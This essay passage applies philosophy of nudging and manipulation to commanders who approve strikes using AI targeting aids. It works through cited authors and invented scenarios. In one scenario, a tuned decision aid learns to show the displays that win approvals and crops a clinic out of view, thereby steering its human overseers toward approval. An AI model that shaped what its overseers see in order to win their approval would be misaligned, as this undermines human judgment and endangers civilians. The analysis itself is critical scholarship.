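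Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with Levy's conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. We can say that a mechanism misfired only if we have an independent account of what it is supposed to do. Otherwise a defender of nudges could count every success as reasoning and every failure as a misfire. Describing the mechanism as fast, effortless and mostly unconscious does not provide that account, because those features only reflect how it works.

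Parmer proposes looking at the rules of thumb that people follow. A person can reason well while a nudge influences her if the rule suits her situation and she can depart from it when she sees reason to. In a variation on the ballot example, the order of names tracks the candidates' quality without the voters knowing it. "Choose the first name" would then produce good results, but it would still be a poor rule for a voter who sees no reason to follow it. Parmer says researchers have not directly tested whether people's own reasons interrupt such habits.

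To pass Parmer's tests, the commander must have some idea of why a high rank counts in favour of a strike, and she must stop when the site is next to a clinic. An officer who approves strikes from the top down because the list starts there would fail the first test, even if the software were excellent.

### Deceiving someone who reasons well

Levy had already defended a narrower class of nudges in *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017). These "nudges to reason" make people more responsive to genuine evidence. One of his examples is a correction of political myths about President Obama's policies. It backfired among conservatives when it came from a liberal think tank through a liberal news channel, but it worked when both sources were conservative. Levy argues that weighing a source's track record and goodwill is part of reasoning, so choosing a messenger to suit the audience appeals to their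 reason rather than tricking them.

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that an influence can engage a person's reasoning and still fail to respect it. For example, a choice between A and B might depend on only two pieces of evidence. Anyone who knew just one would have overriding reason to choose A, while anyone who knew both would have decisive reason to choose B. Someone who withholds one piece leaves the chooser's reasoning intact and exploits it to get her to choose A.

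An invented targeting case has the same structure. Two informants separately report that a building is a command post. Either report would justify a strike by itself, but they match word for word, which shows that somebody planted both. A commander who sees only one report can reason without error and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Keeling also imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper print arguments from the other side to open its readers' minds. He thinks this disrespects readers by assuming they could not have chosen their sources for good reasons. The newspaper case is weaker than the one about withheld evidence, because readers lose nothing and can skip the extra articles.

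Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, says much the same about the newspaper and accepts that nudges can deceive. But every other way of changing minds, including argument, can also deceive, so the possibility of deception doesn't make nudges more suspect than arguments.

That is a fair answer to a critic of nudging, but it does little to reassure the commander, who needs to know whether she is judging the strike herself. A misleading briefing could prevent that just as well as a ranked list. Keeling's example therefore bears on authorship even if Levy is right about nudges, because the selection of evidence can determine what a commander concludes even when her reason is fully engaged.

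### The thirst drug

The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that Levy's defence may be too broad, because it would also cover some interventions that act directly on the brain without the person's consent. In his example, prison staff spray a thirst-inducing drug into the cafeteria air so that prisoners will drink more water. They do this because they believe the prisoners have reason to drink, much as a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level because customers have reason to eat it. The drug also works best on the most dehydrated prisoners, so their response tracks the reason they actually have to drink.

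Douglas asks what it would take for a nudge to give someone a reason. Communicating a recommendation would do it, but he doubts that people usually recognise one in the way products are laid out. In his example, someone who takes every dropped receipt for a tip about where to shop has not recognised a recommendation, even on the rare occasion when somebody left the receipt as one, because she would have believed it was a tip either way. He cites a field experiment in which only 3 of 91 people exposed to a food-placement nudge could identify it afterwards.

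Levy could answer that a nudge gives someone a reason if it conveys that she has one and her response is sensitive to whether she does. But the thirst drug also meets these conditions, and most people would deny that spraying it treats the prisoners as rational. Defenders of nudging must then either find a relevant difference between nudges and the drug or accept that some such drugs do treat people as rational. Douglas presents this as a challenge and leaves both replies open.

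In a military version of the example, a headset stimulates an officer's brain so that she feels alarm in proportion to the aid's score. If the scores are accurate, her alarm tracks the real threat. But if she approves because the headset frightened her, she does not seem to have judged anything. She could question a displayed score of 94 and weigh it against the photograph, whereas she experiences the alarm as her own feeling. The contrast is not perfect, because an officer who knew about the headset could discount her alarm, and Douglas allows for prisoners who stop to consider whether they really want water. Still, it suggests that accurate tracking is not enough for authorship, and that the commander must be able to treat the signal as one consideration among others.

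### When rank is evidence

Ballots usually list names alphabetically or in an order drawn by lot, but a targeting aid can rank sites by how likely they are to be military. A site's rank is then evidence of whether it is a valid target. Suppose that, over many past lists, 90 per cent of first-ranked sites and 60 per cent of tenth-ranked sites proved to be valid military targets. An officer who approved ten first-ranked sites on rank alone would expect one mistake. She would expect four if she approved ten tenth-ranked sites the same way.

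Even a large difference in approval rates can therefore be reasonable. If an officer knew only the rank and required 80 per cent confidence, she would approve every first-ranked site and reject every tenth-ranked one. She would pass Doris's own test, because on learning that rank had influenced her, she could defend its influence by saying that the aid puts the likeliest sites first. She can give this defence only if she knows what the rank measures and has some record of how often it was right. If the aid ranks by urgency, a first-place ranking is no evidence that the site is military.

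Position can also influence her after it has stopped being evidence. Suppose the aid sorts sites by score, and the officer sees the score. Her estimate should then depend on the dossier and the score, because the rank adds nothing further about the site:

P(valid | dossier, score, rank) = P(valid | dossier, score)

A researcher could test whether officers behave accordingly by giving 200 of them the same dossier with the same score. Half would see it at the top of a list of lower-scoring sites, and half at the bottom of a list of higher-scoring ones. If 85 per cent approved it at the top and 70 per cent at the bottom, the difference of 15 percentage points would come from its position in the list, since the building, the evidence and the score were the same.

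If the top position can only encourage approval, then of every 100 officers, 70 would approve the site in either position, 15 would reject it in either position, and 15 would approve it only at the top. The log of a real operation would not identify those last 15, who might sincerely cite the footage as their reason. The other 85 would reach the same verdict in either position, but this doesn't prove that they thought about it.

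If the 15 treated first place as a recommendation, as Levy could say, they counted the same recommendation twice, because the score had already given it to them. This also meets Parmer's demand for an independent account of misfiring, because the mechanism gives weight to a signal that adds no information about the site. Fatigue may also explain part of the gap, because the last site comes late in the session, and an officer whose standard changes from tiredness is not responding to a recommendation. The researcher could separate the two causes by showing the dossier late in the session but marking it "rank 1".

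Even when the commander knows a site's score, its position is properly relevant in one case, when she has only three bombs and needs to know which sites are the best use of them. She then has reason to compare each site with the other eleven, but the comparison gives her no further reason to believe that any one of them is military.

The dossier was presumably a close call for most of the 15 officers, and its position tipped a judgment that was otherwise their own. This is very different from a subliminal command. But whether the dossier came first or last could still decide whether the bomb falls, and its position would give the people inside the building no reason for their deaths.

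### The label "command post"

A label can be evidence in the same way. Suppose 85 per cent of the sites that an aid labelled "command post" turned out to be military, compared with 65 per cent of those it labelled "guarded building". The label may even give the officer information she did not get from the photographs, if the software has compared the aerials on the roof with thousands of others and she has not. She then has good reason to give the label some weight.

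To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to keep the category fixed. In a hypothetical experiment, the aid has one category for buildings from which somebody directs forces, and officers learn in training exactly how reliable it is. One version of the screen shows "command post", and the other shows "building assessed as used to direct forces". With the same dossier and score, 80 per cent of officers approve when shown the first label and 62 per cent when shown the second. Because both labels refer to the same finding with the same reliability, the 18-point difference comes from the wording.

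One possible explanation, from Levy's earlier paper, is that people find claims more believable when they are easy to process, and repetition makes them easier to process. "Command post" is short and familiar, and it may appear on the list, on the map and again at the head of the dossier. The commander would then read it three times, although the aid made only one inference. Awkward wording can have the opposite effect, because people tend to analyze a claim more closely when it is hard to process.

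Labels can also steer which question an officer asks. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy discusses evidence that people asked which actions are obligatory overlook reasons why an action might be impermissible, and vice versa. An officer who sees a target labeled "command post" may ask how soon to strike it, while one who sees "guarded building" may still ask what is inside. Levy does not regard such framing as bypassing reason, because the person may reflect carefully on the question put to her. Even so, she may never consider the reason that should have stopped her.

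Some labels might bypass reason even on Levy's account. Some mechanisms evolved to produce many false alarms because missing a real danger was so harmful. Levy does not count these as part of reasoning because, although they aid survival, they do not reliably track the truth. If a flashing red "HOSTILE" label gets approvals by triggering such a mechanism, his defence of nudges would not cover it, even if the site really was hostile.

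An accurate, calmly worded label can still leave out what matters most. For example, a command post may occupy the basement of a block of flats. An officer who reasons correctly from the label "command post" will conclude that the site is military, but she still has to ask who lives in the flats.

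## Whether recommendations could be presented neutrally

If being at the top of a list gets a site approvals that the evidence does not support, one remedy would be to present nominations neutrally, so that only the evidence affects the commander. Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging, which philosophers call the inevitability argument, implies that this is impossible, because options have to appear in some arrangement and every arrangement influences somebody.

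### The cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could start the line with the food she thinks best for them, the food most likely to make them obese, or the food she thinks they would choose on their own. She could also arrange it at random. Giving people what they would have chosen anyway sounds neutral, but if their choices depend on the order, they may have no earlier preference for her to follow. The argument runs:

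1. The order of the food affects what some customers choose.
2. The director has to put the food in some order.
3. So she cannot avoid influencing her customers.
4. So she should choose the order that leaves them best off.

Thaler's talk *Libertarian Paternalism* (2008) states the last step in one sentence: "Given that we can't avoid meddling, let's meddle in a good way." That step depends on a further premise, that someone who cannot avoid influencing people may do so on purpose. It also has to change for targeting, because the person choosing is not the one with the most to lose. Sunstein and Thaler do mention a variant, "libertarian benevolence", in which choices are arranged to help vulnerable third parties.

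Removing the default doesn't make the presentation neutral. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, cite a finding that initial enrolment in a retirement plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent when workers had to opt out instead of opting in. An employer who wants to avoid influencing the choice could make everyone tick yes or no, but research cited in the paper suggests that this produces more enrolment than opting in and less than opting out. Similarly, a decision aid that waits until the commander presses "approve" or "reject" has no default, but it pushes her to decide now, when the best course might be to wait for another drone pass.

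### What a designer can avoid

Sunstein has sometimes claimed more than the cafeteria example supports. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), he wrote that nudges and choice architecture are both inevitable. In *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging* (2015), Barton and Grüne-Yanoff separate the two by counting an intervention as a nudge only if it is meant to steer people. A cafeteria director has to arrange the food somehow, but she can do so without meaning to steer anyone.

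A cafeteria manager can avoid paternalism, for instance by arranging the food to maximise profit. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill (2014) gives the example of a designer who plans a park purely on cost and beauty. The designer may foresee that open lawns could encourage sport and a Zen garden could encourage meditation, but neither effect is her reason for choosing the plan.

If an engineer lists twelve nominated sites in whatever order the database returns them, the first may get extra approvals even though the engineer is not nudging anyone.

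### Another person's will

Hausman and Welch accept much of this. In passages reproduced by Collins, they say that shaping that nobody can avoid must be permissible, and that a choice is arguably no less a person's own if similar flaws would have affected it anyway. But they insist that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", which accidental influence does not do, however strong it is.

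Till Grüne-Yanoff makes a political version of the objection, arguing that a government with a mandate to nudge gains arbitrary power over its citizens, which reduces their liberty. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls the common worry "alien control", meaning that one party has power over another's life that the other does not control. He replies that such power is acceptable if the people subject to it can control it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard but can have it back at 24 hours' notice, so the partner interferes with her choices on her terms.

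A commander who can re-sort the list, or whose headquarters can order a different layout, has some control of this kind, but the people in the buildings have none.

The objection is also somewhat weaker when the person being steered is a soldier. A commander already takes orders, so being subject to another person's will does not by itself wrong her. Her authorship of the decision depends on whether the layout displaced her own judgment, which can happen even if nobody intended the layout to influence her.

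### Carolyn and Naïve Bill

Ivanković and Moles (2025) reply to the objection in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*. They borrow Carolyn, the food director from Thaler and Sunstein's book, and make her the manager of one school cafeteria. She has a fairly good idea of what customers will choose under every arrangement open to her, including the one that would remain if she did nothing. When a customer complains that she is manipulating him, she answers that she had to pick some arrangement and could not help knowing how it would affect people's choices.

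Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and understands the effects of only one arrangement. If he tries it out on his customers, they can fairly complain, because he could have chosen not to use it.

Carolyn and Bill can both move the food, but to control how the arrangement affects customers, they must also be able to predict those effects. Carolyn has that control whatever she does, while Bill has it only when he uses the arrangement he understands. Ivanković and Moles conclude that it makes little moral difference whether someone in Carolyn's position changes the arrangement or leaves it alone.

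They add a third manager, James, to support this. After the customers get Carolyn sacked, untrained staff happen to lay out the food almost exactly as she did. James, who knows as much as Carolyn, then takes over, sees how the layout will affect customers' choices, and leaves it as it is. Customers seem to have the same grounds for complaint against James as against Carolyn, although he has moved nothing.

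Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* similarly concludes that designers may consider which choices they promote, since they contribute to people's choices whatever they do.

The James example is a good argument against the idea that leaving things alone is innocent, but a weaker one for the claim that intentions don't matter. Someone could know exactly what a layout will do and choose it for another reason, as Grill's park designer does. Ivanković and Moles say that reliable foresight "downplays" the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it, and they cite Joshua Knobe's experiments, in which people often judged a foreseen harm as if it were intended. But they acknowledge that people usually did not judge foreseen benefits that way, so the experiments may be better evidence about blame than about intention. They leave open how much reliable foresight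 shrinks the difference between intending and foreseeing, and put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that difference still affects permissibility.

### Reflection and randomness as ways out

Some critics deny that the influence is inevitable, because people can overcome it by thinking. The law professor Gregory Mitchell cites evidence that asking people for their reasons weakens the effect of framing. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of Jeff, a school pupil who heeds the cafeteria's posters about food placement for a few days, then stops noticing them as his exams approach. Attention is limited, so any arrangement will influence some people when they have none to spare. An aid that made the commander type a reason before each approval might weaken the ranking's influence on her for the first list, but by the fiftieth she might be pasting in the same sentence.

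Other critics would remove the designer by keeping behavioural experts out of the role or by randomising the layout. Ivanković and Moles think keeping experts out is impractical as knowledge of these effects spreads. They also find it hard to imagine a randomised cafeteria, or a doctor who randomises how she explains a diagnosis. True randomness would also allow harmful layouts, such as one that gives the best spot to iron-enriched food, which is dangerous for people with the blood disorder haemochromatosis. Anyone who vetoed those layouts would be acting as a designer again. Ivanković and Moles concede that people could do without a designer in some cases.

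The order of a list of nominations can be randomized, since a computer can shuffle twelve entries instantly. The designer of an aid therefore can't claim, as Carolyn does, that she had no way to avoid steering people by position. But it would make no sense to randomize the other features of the display, such as the cut-off for nominations or the wording of a label.

Grill's own argument is stronger here because it doesn't require influence to be unavoidable. He argues that an artificial setting isn't morally neutral just because nobody intended its effects. If changing it has no downside, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it. He sees nothing wrong with influencing people through their surroundings when the designer has the authority and a legitimate aim, such as by choosing the warning sign most likely to keep people away from a power station. On this view, a contractor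 may be doing something suspect if it arranges nominations to raise the number of strikes, but not if it arranges them to help officers catch more errors.

### Twelve nominations in five arrangements

Suppose one of the commander's twelve nominations is a warehouse on Mill Road, next to a clinic. Each site is scored on how likely it is to be military, and the warehouse has the lowest score on the list. It is also the newest entry. The aid flagged it at 05:40 that morning.

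| Arrangement | Where Mill Road appears | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| By score, highest first | Twelfth | The aid's confidence |
| By time of detection, newest first | First | Recent activity |
| Alphabetically by name | Seventh | The names |
| At random | Anywhere, with a 1 in 12 chance of each place | Whatever the draw put first |
| Unranked map | Beside the clinic | Neighbours, distances and clusters |

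Ordering sites by score, highest first, puts those most likely to be military at the top, and that likelihood is one reason for a strike. It also leaves the doubtful sites until the commander is tired. Reversing the list would show her those sites while she was fresh, so the same scores can produce two orders with different effects.

The time of detection matters when a target may move or when old evidence has become unreliable. But the time on the screen may only be when the software linked the evidence to the target, however old that evidence is.

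Alphabetical order favours the same sites every time, although it seems the most impartial choice because it has nothing to do with the merits of a strike. If the names begin with the category, every "command post" will come before every "weapons store". Spelling also affects the order, since the Iranian city of Qom can be written as Ghom, which would move its sites up the list. Replacing names with numbers might not help. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, notes that television viewers are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort.

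Listing sites in random order favours none of them in advance, but position still influences the commander. In the earlier hypothetical experiment, 85 per cent of officers approved the close-call dossier at the top of a list and 70 per cent approved it at the bottom. If approval falls evenly between those two places, such a dossier has a 77.5 per cent chance of approval before the order is drawn. Afterwards its chance is from 70 to 85 per cent, depending on its place. The main advantage of random order may be that investigators could compare approvals of similar sites in different places and measure how much position mattered.

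Unlike a list, a map doesn't put any site first, and the commander decides which one to open. If somebody has marked clinics on the map, it also shows her the clinic, which none of the lists does. But the designer still chooses the colours, the size of the markers and the area that appears when the map opens. Sites that are close together can also be mistaken for one site. On a map, the school in Minab could easily have looked like part of the naval base beside it.

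Sunstein accepts that designers can aim for particular kinds of neutrality, such as neutrality among religions or between men and women. Listing sites in random order is neutral in this limited way, because it favors no site. That may not be desirable when the sites differ. A display that gives equal prominence to a confirmed rocket launcher and a possible bakery leaves out something the commander needs to know.

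### Testing the layout on officers

A designer could test the effect of each arrangement. Suppose she gives 500 officers the same twelve dossiers, with 100 officers using each arrangement. She knows that nine of the sites are military and three are not. Officers using the list ordered by score make 810 correct approvals and 120 mistaken ones. Those using the map make 720 correct and 60 mistaken.

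These results would put the designer roughly in Carolyn's position. Ivanković and Moles set a low bar for reliable prediction. Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which options a layout will promote or impede, but she may make occasional mistakes. She needs to predict only how a group will behave, as a casino can expect to profit over many plays without knowing who will pull which lever. The tests might still mislead the designer if officers in a quiet room behave differently from officers who have been awake all night. Grill notes that much of the evidence on nudging has this weakness because it comes from isolated laboratory studies.

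The designer must also know the effects of every arrangement available to her, including the current one. Ivanković and Moles discuss Bridget, who can predict the effects of several arrangements but not the rest, and conclude that she does not know enough. This is awkward for procurement, because a company that tests a single layout, finds that it raises approvals and installs it is in Bill's position and open to the complaint against him. If it tests nothing, it avoids that complaint because it has no control over the effects. Sending an untested display to war would still be reckless, but that is a different charge from manipulation.

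Ivanković and Moles hold that a manager who can foresee the harm from the iron-enriched food is accountable for it, whether she placed the food there or merely left it. By the same reasoning, if the designer keeps the score-ordered list after seeing her results, she is accountable for the additional mistaken approvals, even if an earlier contractor chose the layout.

The designer can't choose a layout from her results alone. Switching from the list to the map would prevent 60 mistaken approvals but also 90 correct ones. How to weigh those depends on the consequences of missing a target and how many people a mistaken strike would kill. Ivanković and Moles say that their argument is neutral about which way a layout should steer people. Hausman notes that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. The designer's answer key records only whether each site was military, so approving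 a strike on a military site counts as correct however many civilians it would kill.

A designer concerned with authorship could use a different test. She could add a clinic to the photographs in one dossier for half of the officers and compare their verdicts with those of the other half. If the clinic reduced approval from 80 to 70 per cent with the ordered list and from 80 to 35 per cent with the map, the officers using the map would be giving it much more weight. The layout that does best on this test may not produce the fewest mistakes, because officers who copy an accurate ranking will seldom be wrong, even if they hardly look at the photographs. The designer would then have to decide how many additional mistaken strikes, if any, to accept for fuller judgment, and she would be making that decision even if she kept the existing screen.

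## Whether there can be manipulation without a manipulator

A designer who tests layouts on officers chooses one knowing how it affects their decisions. Software can also run such comparisons by itself. If a decision aid records which displays lead to approvals and shows those displays more often, it may steer officers in a way that nobody chose. Many people would call this manipulation if a person had picked the same displays for the same effect, but philosophers disagree about whether the word applies when no person did.

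Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons, and with coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three rough groups: influence that bypasses or undermines reason, trickery, and pressure.

### Four routes to Mill Road

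In the previous section's example, a warehouse on Mill Road, next to a clinic, had the lowest score of the commander's twelve nominations. Suppose she approves a strike on it. Any of these histories could lie behind her approval:

- The tuned aid: a contractor set the software to try out displays and keep those that officers approve most often. It now shows warehouses in tight close-up, because officers approved more of them that way. The close-up of Mill Road cuts off the clinic.
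- The quota: her superior demands eight approvals from every list of twelve. She has seven, and Mill Road makes eight.
- The decoys: the enemy parks plywood rocket launchers in the yard, hoping to draw a strike that wastes a bomb and damages the clinic. The score rises, and the site moves from twelfth place to first.
- The fault: a software update accidentally reverses the list. The screen shows ranks but not scores, so she takes Mill Road for the aid's strongest nomination.

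### Hidden influence and intended mistakes

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They connect covertness directly to authorship, because someone who knows that another person is trying to steer her can take that into account when she decides, but she cannot do this with an influence she never notices.

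Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is quite open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may see what he is doing. Klenk also borrows a wartime case in which Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. Those soldiers know the promise is a trick. But white soldiers aren't sure that everyone knows it, the units stop trusting one another, and the army withdraws the African American troops.

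Susser and his co-authors can answer cases of open pressure. If the daughter could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, a bad reason moved her but the decision was still hers. Klenk also objects that their definition makes manipulation depend on the target's luck. If an analyst happened to spot the grain of the plywood, the enemy would not have manipulated anyone. That seems a minor problem, since we can say that the enemy tried to manipulate the analyst and failed.

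In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle instead defined manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do, which is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something of little relevance. The norms are those the manipulator accepts, much as lying depends on what the liar believes to be true.

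This fits deception well but pressure badly. Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a student who drinks to keep his place in a fraternity need not have acquired any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle accepted in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that trickery and pressure each cover only some of the clear cases. His 2025 "Mistake Account" covers both by counting giving in to manipulative pressure as a mistake too, namely acting against one's own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure works that way.

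### Indifference and function

Klenk originally defined manipulation as follows: one person manipulates another if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons for it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, calls this the indifference view. On this view, a manipulator wants an effective method, and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain which one he picks.

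The later version also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function, so on this view a web page or a video recommender can manipulate. A web page that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no single employee intended this. A video recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and showing them reasons to watch plays no part in how it selects videos.

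In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines. They summarise their argument in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) with an invented case. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos that people will find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because even people who find the videos repulsive keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this and so didn't manipulate anyone, yet the viewers seem manipulated.

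Removing intention from the definition makes it too broad, which Pepp and her colleagues illustrate with Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. To exclude such cases, Pepp and her colleagues add the condition that a feature manipulates only if it is present partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The propaganda meets this condition because keeping people watching is part of why it is on the screen, whereas the stranger looks like the ex-partner for reasons unrelated to how Daniel is likely to react.

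### Who manipulates the commander

| Case | Hidden influence | Intended mistake | Indifference | Intention-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned aid | The aid, if software can target a weakness | Nobody | The aid | The aid |
| Quota | Nobody | The superior, if he expects her to act against her better judgment | The superior | Probably nobody |
| Decoys | The enemy | The enemy | The enemy | The enemy, if false evidence subverts reasoning |
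| Fault | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires an attempt to mislead. The contractor who tuned the aid wanted accurate strikes and knew nothing about the close-ups, so by that definition nobody manipulated the commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the possibility of relaxing the requirement of intent and calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from misleading people. The manipulation would then trace back to the contractor, who never checked what the software had learned.

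Klenk agrees with Pepp's group about the cropped photograph, but they would disagree if the aid had learned something more helpful. Suppose it learned that officers approve more sites when the footage is sharp, because they can see the launchers for themselves. Those officers are deciding rationally, so on the intention-free account they are not being manipulated. On Klenk's account they are, because the aid selected sharp footage only to get approvals. He says a politician also manipulates voters if she gives them good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it herself. The intention-free verdict seems the better guide to authorship with today's screen, because sharp footage helps officers judge. Klenk's verdict is a useful warning that the next update might replace the sharp footage with a red border that gets more approvals.

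The quota divides the accounts differently. It is an open incentive that the commander can weigh. If her superior believes that every list contains eight good targets, he isn't asking her to make a mistake. If he knows that some don't and relies on her fear for her career, he manipulates her on Noggle's later account, provided she approves Mill Road against her better judgment. If she coolly decides that her career matters more than the clinic, she has chosen badly but without weakness of will. Klenk would call the superior a manipulator in all these versions, as long as he chose the quota for its results, because a quota gives her no information about the warehouse.

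The intention-free account has some trouble with the decoys, even though they look like the easiest case. Like the withheld evidence in Keeling's example, a convincing decoy leads the commander's sound reasoning to a false conclusion, so it doesn't bypass that reasoning. Pepp and her colleagues would have to count this as subverting her reasoning, which their summary allows as an alternative to bypassing it.

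On all four accounts, the fault is not manipulation, because the reversed order is no more aimed at the commander than the stranger's face is at Daniel. But suppose that approvals rise after the update and the contractor's system automatically keeps any change that raises them. A month later, the commander's screen looks the same as it did on the first day, but the reversed order is still there partly because it gets approvals. On the indifference and intention-free accounts, what began as an accident may now be manipulation.

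### Whether the label matters for authorship

If the same screen can be innocent in April and manipulative in May, we cannot learn much about what happened in the commander's head from calling it manipulative. Susser and his co-authors would disagree, because they think manipulation displaces its target as the decision-maker. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued nearly the opposite in 2005. She said that manipulation does not deprive its target of her own choice, because it typically presupposes that she will make one.

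Massimo Renzo's 2025 account explains how both thoughts can seem right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that manipulators exploit their target's capacity to respond to reasons, rather than bypassing it, so that her own deliberation serves their ends. The decoys work this way, since plywood launchers would be useless against a commander who approved sites at random. The enemy succeeds only because she looks at the yard and draws the sensible conclusion.

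A commander can therefore be manipulated and still exercise judgment. She decides to destroy a rocket launcher, though not to destroy an empty warehouse, just as the Minab officer may have decided to hit a military building but not a school. With the cropped photograph, she is similarly the author of a decision to strike a warehouse, but not of a decision to strike one beside a clinic. By contrast, an officer who approves every nomination without reading it has only ratified them, even if nobody manipulated him.

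Klenk also separates the two questions. His definition covers manipulative action but not what it is to be manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way, so technology can manipulate people by making injustice possible. On that proposal, whether the commander was manipulated depends on whether what led to her approval was fair, which is again a different question from whether she judged the strike.

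The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than finding the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. For authorship, the relevant questions are whether the influence kept the commander from judging the site and whether it hid a fact she needed to judge it.

### Professor Plum

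The label might still matter indirectly if another person's intention damages a decision in a way that chance does not. Philosophers of free will have examined this question with much more drastic examples, in which someone reprograms a person's mind. Their main concern is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think that people could be free and morally responsible in a deterministic world. Derk Pereboom argues that they could not, using four cases that De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and he meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as being responsive to reasons:

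1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish and guarantees that he will decide to kill.
2. Manipulators programmed him in advance to reason and act this way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that instilled the same tendencies in him.
4. He acquired those tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world with no manipulators.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in case 1 and that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters. It follows that Plum is not responsible in case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

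Michael McKenna reverses the argument. He says an open-minded person should be undecided about case 4 and, if the cases don't differ, about case 1 as well. This is a "hard-line" reply because McKenna doesn't treat manipulation as an excuse. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) concedes that the opposite judgment is intuitively attractive.

"Soft-line" replies accept that Plum is not responsible in some of the cases and look for a difference between those cases and the rest. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes a prominent one, which holds that people are responsible only if no one has intentionally manipulated them. Other soft-liners focus on the button in case 1. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the neuroscientists in that case damage Plum's capacity to act intentionally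 at all. If so, case 1 shows little about people who still deliberate for themselves, as the commander does when she studies the decoys.

### A storm instead of a manipulator

We can test whether the manipulator's intention matters by removing it and keeping everything else the same. In a case imagined by Alfred Mele, Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values overnight with a killer's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values, and does it. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes much the same change because of a strange electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the psychologists' intentions are probably not why Sally isn't responsible.

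Philosophers disagree about what these cases show. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, identify a family of "manipulator-focused" views, on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. On rival "bypassing" views, the damage comes from a change that bypassed the person's own capacities for controlling her mental life, whoever or whatever caused the change. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like Natalie's favour the manipulator-focused views, but De Marco replies that they give a defender of bypassing no reason to switch.

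A targeting example can be simpler, because only the commander's evidence changes and not her values. If the plywood launchers were instead old irrigation pipes that happened to look like launchers from above, the picture would be the same, the score would rise by the same amount, and she would reason in the same way. So if she is the author of her decision to strike when the pipes mislead her, she is equally its author when the enemy does. The same holds whether a hacker reverses the list on purpose or an update does it by accident.

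Someone who holds a manipulator-focused view could answer that with the decoys, the strike carries out the enemy's plan. It does, and that is a good reason to blame the enemy. But authorship concerns the commander's relation to the reasons for and against the strike, not her relation to the enemy, and the enemy's intention alone does not seem to damage her relation to those reasons.

### Influences that adapt to her checks

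Intention does often come with the ability to adapt, which damages authorship. If the commander asks for a second picture from a lower angle, the pipes will look like pipes, but an enemy who expected the request may have put heaters under the plywood and arranged convincing radio traffic.

Suppose chance resemblances make 100 harmless sites look military, and the commander has two independent checks, each of which catches half the errors that reach it. She will approve 25 of the sites by mistake. If an enemy has prepared for both checks, so that each catches only a tenth of the errors, she will approve 81. She may think just as hard in both cases, but against the enemy her decisions respond much less to the facts that should have led her to reject a site.

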